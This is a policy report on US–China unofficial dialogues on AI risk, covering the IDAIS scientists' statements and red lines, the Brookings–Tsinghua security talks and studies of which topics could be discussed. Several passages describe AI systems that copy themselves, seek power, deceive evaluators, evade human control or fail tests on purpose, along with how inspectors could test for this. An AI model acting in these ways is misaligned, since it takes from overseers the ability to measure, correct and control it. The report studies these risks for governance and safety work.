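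Few subjects meet every criterion. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has taken up the misuse of AI by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues that both countries want to protect their infrastructure and public safety from such groups. Chan suggests several next steps, including coordinating on what models must refuse to tell users about biological weapons. Otherwise, someone who gets a refusal from an American model could try a Chinese one, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". But in a reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear technology easier to regulate. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, adds that any measures must leave room for economic development, which could rule out broad limits on who gets advanced AI.

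### Common ground on paper

One way to find promising subjects for dialogue is to look for agreement in existing Chinese and American documents. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or type of governance each dealt with. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements through discussion.

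The researchers found strong overlap on only four subjects, none of them specifically about catastrophe: making AI systems reliable, telling users how they work, using AI to improve safety, and bringing different groups together to discuss AI policy. The overlap on dangerous capabilities was moderate. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological risks, but a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. The main American document addressed how much a model would add to what people could already find on the internet. They found some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of such systems in the American documents.

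Similar policies can also have different purposes. American companies had promised outside testing, partly to provide an independent check. A white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba described outside testers as an option for firms that could not run the tests themselves.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They leave reliability and robustness to technical standards bodies. For Track II they suggest newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or using AI to help test other AI systems.

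The study is a useful guide to where a conversation could start, but its American half is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive branch documents. The most important was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Siddiqui and colleagues also excluded subjects they considered too sensitive, so their results cannot show whether talks on those subjects would work. They acknowledge that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. One of the two lead researchers works at the Safe AI Forum, and the study recommends a topic for that organisation's dialogues.

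### What former negotiators expect

Agreement on paper does not mean that talks would succeed. In Kimmel's 2026 poll, seven former US officials and six people from Track II and AI safety work rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and on value in reducing serious risks. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' study, so the poll is partly a test of their list. Kimmel found the respondents through personal contacts and referrals. The Track II participants were more hopeful than the former negotiators about nearly every topic.

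The former officials gave two topics a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement in 2024. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries use.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI could enable; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The former officials had given the first three no better than an even chance. A topic can therefore rank highly on the combined measure because it is important, even if the people with the most negotiating experience expect little from it.

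Kimmel discusses the rankings without giving average scores. The groups were so small that a single respondent who changed a rating from 1 to 5 would raise the average by 0.57 points in the group of seven and 0.67 in the group of six. One or two unusually hopeful people could also raise a group's average ratings on every topic. The poll included no former Chinese officials, who might have ranked the topics differently.

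Still, the former officials' experience gives good reasons to expect such a gap. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A 2015 promise not to support commercial cyber theft depended on each government's intent, and neither trusted the other to judge it.

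Even subjects that seem easy can take a long time to agree on. The 2024 nuclear agreement stated only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at the official talks in Geneva that year, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Better technical proposals would not have resolved this difference in priorities.

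The ratings are about official talks, so a low score is not necessarily a reason to keep a subject off an unofficial agenda. If official talks would fail because nobody knows how to check that a promise is being kept, scientists could work on methods of checking. If they would fail because of a dispute over Taiwan, more science would not help, but participants could have a proposal ready for when relations improved. Kimmel's poll did not separate these reasons, and one that did would be more useful to a convenor choosing subjects.

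### How safety talks can leak know-how

Guest and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked which subjects Track II participants could discuss without harming their country's security. They relied on reasoning and published research, and did not poll experts or observe meetings. They worried that participants could spread know-how or reveal how strong a country's or company's systems already were.

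Discussing safety techniques can spread know-how, because many of these techniques also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. This can make harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model better at doing what its users want. Someone who explained how to do it well could help a rival improve its products or weapons.

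Methods for testing models can also improve their performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". An evaluator can use this instruction to find out what a model can do, but it also improves performance on many tasks.

Participants can reveal how strong a system is without sharing technical details. If an American mentions that a company has begun testing whether its models can help design a virus, listeners may suspect that an unreleased model is close to having that ability. They may draw a similar conclusion about hacking ability, rightly or wrongly, if the Americans mostly want to talk about cyberattacks. A rival could use such information to find weaknesses, or act more boldly once it knew what it faced.

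It is less clear whether this would also speed up an AI race. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of technology races. In the older model, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In the newer one, this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

They sort possible subjects into seven themes. In each, the risk rises as the discussion moves towards unpublished details.

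| Theme | Lower-risk subject | Riskier subject |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | How to arrange outside audits | Which dangerous capability a company has just begun testing for |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which abilities of unreleased models most need regulation |
| International rules | Which institutions or red lines the world needs | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
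| Spread to other countries | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect model weights from theft |
| Causes of catastrophe | What published research implies | Safety problems in unreleased models |
| Safety techniques | Detecting abnormal behaviour | Improving training with human feedback |
| Safety tests | Whether a model can evade oversight | Whether a model can help make weapons |

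Detecting abnormal behaviour is a fairly safe subject. A detector looks for signs that something has gone wrong, such as an input very different from the model's training data. American and Chinese researchers could try their detectors on the same public model and compare how many dangerous inputs each missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. Both sides would learn to catch more failures, but the detectors would not make the model more capable, and false alarms might slow it down. The main danger is that someone explains how a detector works inside an unreleased model and gives away part of that model's design, which researchers can avoid by using a public model.

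Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon is much riskier to discuss. A model may fail a simple test but do better with different prompts or extra training, so evaluators try these to draw out its best performance. If they explain what worked, listeners learn how to make another model more useful to a weapons programme. A good test would also let a rival measure its progress towards such a model. Advice that applies only to very capable models also suggests that the speaker has one.

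Participants could still discuss how to organise these tests without revealing the test questions or the methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. For example, they could compare views on how much access outside auditors need and how to reward them for looking hard for problems.

Guest and Williams's main precaution is to keep to public information, even though the most useful evidence about a new danger may come from an unreleased model. They also suggest studying whether debriefing participants after a meeting would help correct exaggerated impressions of the other side's abilities. Their advice does not cover espionage against participants.

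Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical cooperation and judged research on verification and shared safety protocols less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A protocol can set down what both sides already know. Verification can confirm a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, without revealing much else. But inspectors might learn how a data centre is secured, and a rival that helped design the verification tools could hide a flaw in them that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which limited the resolution of sensors on surveillance flights.

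Rivals have shared sensitive safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing other weapons secrets. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the rest of a system, so the precedent supports sharing only some of them.

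### Loss of control or misuse

The International Dialogues on AI Safety focus heavily on loss of control, and Xiao and colleagues report that US-Chinese Track II meetings have also discussed it. But people who want governments to act disagree about whether it is a good topic to start with.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, contains both views. Alvin Wang Graylin expects Chinese regulators to show little interest in proposals about loss of control. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and Chinese developers mostly treated it as following the rules. He thinks cooperation against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks may be more workable.

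Officials and some Chinese experts seem to agree that misuse by nonstate actors is a promising subject for talks. After the presidents met in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that official talks would aim to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls such misuse perhaps the most promising area, and discusses malfunctions of advanced systems next. Xiao thinks that broad social effects, such as those on children and jobs, may be the least politically sensitive subject. But talks confined to these social effects would do little about catastrophic risk.

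In the same Asia Society report, Paul Triolo writes that Chinese thinking on AI safety is changing quickly. A Beijing institute led by Zeng Yi now studies catastrophic risks from autonomous AI, and President Xi told the conference that AI must always remain under human control. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, had already collected statements from Chinese and American experts who feared that AI could escape human control. But they looked specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so the collection does not show how common such fears were.

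More recent evidence suggests that Beijing may have its own reasons to worry about loss of control, even if Chinese companies do not yet treat it as a priority. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. However, the framework is only guidance and gives independent evaluators no legal right to monitor training. In September 2026, China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). An unnamed US official told the newspaper that the warning reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

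Graylin may be right about which proposals regulators would accept now. But that is a weaker reason to keep loss of control out of Track II than out of official talks, because Track II convenors can invite the Chinese scientists who already study it. Some Americans want it in official talks too. Before the September summit, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged both governments to discuss how to keep human control over AI despite their competition.

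Misuse is also a harder subject than it first appears. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so Bessent's aim of keeping advanced models away from non-state actors could conflict with Xi's policy of sharing Chinese AI openly. The governments disagree about what counts as misuse. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Guest and Williams warn that techniques for blocking harmful requests could also block political ones.

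The risk of leaks further complicates the choice of subject, because biological and cyber misuse, which governments find easier to accept, may be harder for scientists to discuss in detail. Cooperation against misuse may eventually require sharing sensitive tests, which Guest and Williams advise against. They think tests of whether a model can evade oversight are safer to discuss, because a rival would have less use for a model that escapes its own operators. Even these tests carry some risk, since methods for measuring how well a model acts on its own could help developers build better AI agents.

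Incident reporting is a promising subject because the two sides could work on it without settling this dispute. When AI agents attack a company's computers, the victim may not know at first whether criminals sent them or a developer lost control of them. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin heard a proposal for shared categories of AI incident, a common reporting format and agreed thresholds for deciding which cases are most urgent. The proposal was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which American and Soviet leaders signed while expecting to remain adversaries. Bucknall and colleagues include incident standards among the protocols they consider suitable for cooperation, though participants would still have to agree on how much a report should reveal about the system involved.

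## The scientists' statements: International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought leading scientists from China and the West together five times since October 2023. Participants have issued a joint statement after every meeting. In the first four, they emphasized the danger that AI could escape human control. The fifth, from London in April 2026, is mostly about criminals and terrorists who could use AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons.

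### Organisers and format

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation.

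Gardels places this meeting at Bletchley Park, but the organisers' record, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The two are easy to confuse because the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the day after the scientists released their statement. According to the same record, the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs. Its known funders are foundations.

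The scientists usually agree on a statement and then present it to people with more power. In Beijing they held technical and policy discussions on the first day and met senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The executives included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice, policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on the second day. These meetings let officials question Chinese and foreign scientists together, which they cannot do with a published statement. But it was the organisers who described the officials as enthusiastic, and officials may express enthusiasm out of politeness for proposals they do not intend to adopt.

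| Meeting | Signatories | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | Joint call for registration, audits and red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Five specific red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Emergency plans, safety cases and verification research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Evidence of deception by existing models |
| London, April 2026 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and others | Focus on misuse by non-state actors |

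The numbers come from the lists IDAIS published. A second set of lists from the organisers differs by one or two names for each of the first three meetings.

### From Ditchley Park to the Beijing red lines

*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) contains the text of the first statement and a list of its signatories. Most of the 19 signatories were academics, and four worked at Chinese institutions. The signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, track accidents and require independent audits. They also wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

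The signatories also proposed red lines, without deciding what they should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Nobody can do this reliably with a model the public has already downloaded, which may be one reason the signatories wanted registration to cover open-source copies.

The Beijing meeting five months later filled this gap. More than half of its signatories worked at Chinese institutions. They included the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists their five red lines, each of which depends on a word or phrase that still needs a definition.

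| Red line | What no AI system should do | Needs defining |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | "Approval" |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | "Unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "Substantially" |
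| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own | "Serious" losses |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four lines | "Consistently" |

The power-seeking line concerns what a system does, while the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what it is able to do. An obedient model that could copy itself but never tried would still cross the replication line. This makes these three lines strict but also easier to test before release, because testers can tell the model to try.

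To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted countries to adopt common standards, and they wanted an international audit to check national rules. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross a line. The threat of losing markets would probably work better against small countries than against the United States or China, whose markets are very large.

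### The three Venice proposals

The Venice signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first employee of a leading Western AI company to sign, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at a Singaporean government agency. Ong's participation made the meeting Track 1.5, strictly speaking. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains the signatories' three proposals.

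The scientists wanted national AI safety authorities to make emergency preparedness agreements, with an international body to bring them together. Countries would register models, report incidents, make contingency plans and agree on tripwires, meaning warning signs that trigger a response.

Their safety assurance framework would begin with early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims, and governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. After release, automatic checks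 could shut the model down if it began working in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

The third proposal was for independent research on safety and verification, funded by many governments and philanthropists. The research was meant to let countries check claims made by developers, and eventually by other countries, without learning other secrets. The signatories suggested audits, software records of what a developer did, and mechanisms in AI chips.

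Each proposal depends on the others. Suppose a company registers a new model and tests show that it has passed an early-warning threshold for biological weapons. The company would write a safety case and auditors would examine it. The national authority could warn its foreign counterparts, who would want some way to confirm that the company had installed the safeguards it described.

The requirement for a safety case is the most demanding part. The signatories admitted that the science needed to control very advanced systems did not yet exist. If governments took the requirement literally, they would have to stop development above the threshold until it did. Some signatories might welcome this, but they did not explicitly call for a pause.

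### Shanghai and London

Shanghai AI Laboratory joined the Safe AI Forum and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in hosting the July 2025 meeting, which ended the day before the World AI Conference opened. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a recap of that conference, finds that much of the scientists' "Shanghai Consensus" repeated earlier statements. The main change was that participants no longer described the danger as mostly in the future. They wrote that some existing systems had shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts.

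The signatories asked developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, hire people to attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor the models before and after release. They asked states to agree on red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design, so developers would not have to add safeguards afterwards.

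Two of the new signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and helps set standards. The scientists again met senior officials and company executives. Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official account mentions AI safety but not which risks they discussed.

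The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories expected non-state actors with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted a legal compact under which a certain level of hacking ability would trigger testing and delay a model's release. Trusted defenders would get access first, so they could repair software before attackers reached it.

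The signatories suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, because users can easily strip out safeguards that developers add later. They also wanted countries to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would help even if a model's safeguards failed. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as a future danger, and said the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it.

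The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ. In the English text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English definition of a non-state actor covers criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese definition covers anyone acting without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a government could therefore meet the English definition but not the Chinese one. These differences matter little because the statement is not binding, but they would matter a great deal in a treaty.

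### How inspectors could test for self-replication

The Beijing red line on replication covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, but it does not specify what counts as copying. Moving a file cannot be enough, since ordinary software does that. A more useful definition might be that the system, without anyone's approval, gets a working copy of itself running on a computer its operators do not control. Approval is also hard to define, because a person who gives an AI agent a large task may not know how many copies of itself the agent will start.

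Self-improvement is harder to define. Developers already use AI to write code and evaluate new models. A researcher could technically approve every change without really examining it, and research may then proceed almost as fast as it would without human approval.

Testers could measure replication by building a sealed network, placing the model's weights on one computer and telling the model to get a copy running on another. They would have to try different instructions and tools to get the model's best performance, though it might still fail on purpose. The red line on deception supports the others, because every other test is unreliable if the model can hide its abilities.

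The threshold should leave time to react. Suppose replication takes five independent steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each. It would succeed in 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of attempts. If its chance on each step rose to 90%, it would succeed in 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Testers who counted only complete successes could miss how close the model was to the line. An early-warning threshold based on single steps would give them more notice.

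Testers would also need many attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, they could disagree about whether a rate just under 1% is acceptable for a model that millions of people use.

Finally, someone has to run the test and be able to act on the result. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication and several other dangers, and an accompanying technical report evaluates 18 models against them. This is progress on measurement, but the laboratory also develops models, so it is not an independent inspector.

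An outside inspector would need to confirm that the company released the same model it had submitted for testing. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights could show this without revealing them, if the inspector could also check what was running on the company's computers. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access. Even an ally's inspectors can have trouble getting access. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The two countries could more realistically start by each running the same test on its own models and exchanging results, although each would have to trust the other's testers.

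### Citation and influence

A government or company may cite the scientists, reach a similar position independently, or change its policy because of them. Only the last is influence, and it is by far the hardest to document.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), lists the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements in its references. A World Economic Forum (2025) article on limits to AI behaviour refers to the Beijing statement and also gives unauthorised self-replication as an example. People who write about AI governance evidently know the statements, but neither organisation can order a developer to obey them.

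Later declarations resemble the statements more closely. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 200 prominent people including Hinton, sought an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The Shanghai participants had asked for verifiable red lines two months earlier. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a follow-up by The Future Society, one of the call's organisers, goes beyond the Beijing list to cover autonomous weapons, critical infrastructure and human rights. Many people outside the dialogues had also campaigned for red lines by July 2026, when, according to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named them as one of four priorities for AI.

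The same scientists also appear in other projects. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Russell, Yao and Zhang are named in it. Several IDAIS signatories contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. They may have taken ideas from one project to another, or they may have held the same views without IDAIS.

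Chinese officials worried about control of AI before the dialogues began. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador warning the Security Council in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley Park meeting, that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". China's main AI standards body has since identified deception and disobedience by models as risks, both of which IDAIS participants had discussed. The standards body could also draw on reports from industry, so the timing alone does not show that the dialogues influenced it.

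President Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, which cautions that he may not mean what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power.

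CAICT provides a more specific sign of the statement's possible influence. Days after two of its staff signed the Shanghai Consensus, its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned publicly that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CAICT and its partners also released new voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, which promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields". The commitments do not define those risks, so a company can sign without accepting any of the five Beijing red lines. CAICT had already published a first version in December 2024, so its staff may have signed the Shanghai Consensus because the institute was already moving in that direction.

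Companies and laboratories can also influence the scientists. The Venice signatories acknowledged that their safety framework built on companies' existing voluntary policies. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, had proposed yellow warning lines below red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice participants endorsed early-warning thresholds. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement. The laboratory may therefore have influenced IDAIS and later drawn on IDAIS for its own framework.

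Laws are also hard to trace to the statements because regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks have long used registration, incident reports and audits. Legislators could require these of AI developers without having read the scientists. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang claims that many governments, including China's, have used the statements in writing policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but is also a co-founder of the dialogues and gives no example there. Participants in Pugwash made similar claims that later proved hard to confirm. A named regulation and a drafter willing to explain where its wording came from would be much better evidence.

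### Did the signatories already agree?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed in Beijing, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines. The lists of signatories give some support to the objection that the organisers had invited people who already agreed. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement. Six people are listed on all four statements from 2023 to 2025, and two of them, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave, led the organisations that ran the meetings. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, signed none of the four. He has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks.

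The statements are also not binding. In Beijing the scientists wrote that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, in London, they wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. They asked for access controls and delayed releases, and did not use the words "red line". The major American companies did not accept the legal compact that the scientists wanted. In September 2026 six of them signed a White House accord on voluntary measures with no formal enforcement mechanism.

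Defenders of the statements can answer that public agreement shows each side that experts on the other side share its concern. How much anyone learns from this depends on who signs. Bengio had warned about AI for some time, so his signature was no surprise. A signature from someone at a Chinese state institute or a company that profits from AI is more informative, provided that person would not have signed whatever their superiors asked them to.

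Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese institute is seriously worried about loss of control. If worried institutes let their staff sign a statement 60% of the time and unworried ones 20%, a signature should raise the official's estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. If Beijing's approval makes both kinds equally likely to let their staff sign, the estimate should stay at 30%.

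The reply is therefore strongest against the claim that Chinese scientists do not care about catastrophic risk. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government or any company will accept burdensome limits. Companies whose staff sign could provide some of that evidence by publishing what share of their research budget goes to safety. The Ditchley Park and Beijing signatories asked for that share to be at least a third.

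## Dialogues among security and policy experts

What a dialogue publishes affects how frankly people speak and how much outsiders can learn. The IDAIS scientists publish a statement after every meeting, but Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, published nothing about their dialogue on AI and national security for its first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks this took pressure off the conversations, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion among members of both teams. Other security and policy dialogues publish a text that both delegations have negotiated, or a summary by the organisers.

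### Brookings and Tsinghua

Brookings proposed the dialogue to Fu Ying in July 2019, when Tsinghua hosted a forum with a session on AI, according to Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS. The first round took place that October. The Americans worried about an arms race. An AI system had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and the two countries had hardly any way to ask each other what they were building for their militaries. Meserole's team wanted to start with just the two countries because it believed that norms on nuclear weapons had emerged between the superpowers before spreading more widely.

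By January 2025, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, had led the American delegation for about two years. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists Xiao first among the Chinese team. The list has 17 names, including two retired senior colonels, and ends by mentioning "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". These unnamed members could include serving officials, which would make the meetings Track 1.5.

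Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Meserole considers the memos on AI system failures among the most useful. According to Meserole, each side learned from them that the other understood these failures, which weakened the argument that caution is pointless because the rival will cut corners anyway. Meserole gives no example of a military decision that changed as a result.

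The teams also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution began with simple hypothetical cases, including one on AI and nuclear weapons. Schneider wrote them so that either country could have caused the accident, which made them easier to discuss without blaming anyone. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to understand how an AI error could escalate. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and each team's choices showed the other which dangers it feared most.

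By April 2024, according to Brookings, the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that people must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents endorsed the nuclear principle later that year. "Appropriate" oversight can be interpreted in many ways. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents, so the Chinese team had less official material to explain.

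Catastrophic risk became more prominent later. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams compared terms such as "existential risk", and Michael Sellitto of the frontier company Anthropic chaired a session on ranking AI risks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). A year later, more than 40 people discussed loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, and how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). The IDAIS scientists were moving in the opposite direction, from loss of control towards the risks from criminals and terrorists, so two quite different groups ended up with similar agendas. This suggests that neither set of concerns is limited to one profession, although both groups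 could also draw on the same published reports.

The teams disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, said in January 2025 that current methods would not lead to it. Dong Ting attributed the gap between the teams partly to Chinese start-ups' need to earn revenue sooner, which makes them concentrate on practical uses. Xiao added that experts within China were arguing fiercely over the same question.

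This affects the agenda because a delegation that expects AGI soon will want to discuss limits on it now, while a more sceptical one may prefer to discuss drones. Schneider suggested asking instead when leaders would *believe* a system was good enough to make strategic decisions for them. They might hand over those decisions even if the system was not AGI.

### A disagreement in print

The dialogue's most informative publication may be an essay with three signed replies. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson asks how the two governments could decide which AI-related military crises to prevent first. They could multiply the probability of each kind of crisis by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could also count the foreseeable ways each kind of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to military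 use.

These methods can give different answers. Suppose a faulty drone could start a crisis in 20 foreseeable ways and a faulty nuclear warning system in two. Counting scenarios would put the drone first, even though the warning system could do far more damage.

Kahl, Xiao and another CISS scholar, Sun Chenghao, replied separately, and they differ on the obstacles to cooperation. Kahl stresses the difficulty of verification. The same software can run on military and civilian networks, and an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell might also discover the system's weaknesses. Kahl still proposes specific measures, such as having the two countries notify each other of drone swarm exercises and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

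Xiao puts more weight on mistrust, and sees American export controls and investment restrictions as an important cause. Sun also thinks agreements will be fragile without political trust, and adds that the person supposedly in control of a weapon often does little more than approve what the system proposes. If so, both countries could promise human control without changing much, unless each could show the other how that control works.

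Better inspection methods would help a great deal if Kahl is right about the main obstacle, but if Xiao is right, they would help less until the wider relationship improved.

### Mutual interest without trust

In the Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva, Ryan Hass called the dialogue's progress "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the talks become much more productive. Xiao and Zhu similarly wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions from 2019 to 2024 "progressed haltingly". Xiao has also said that new sanctions made it harder to meet.

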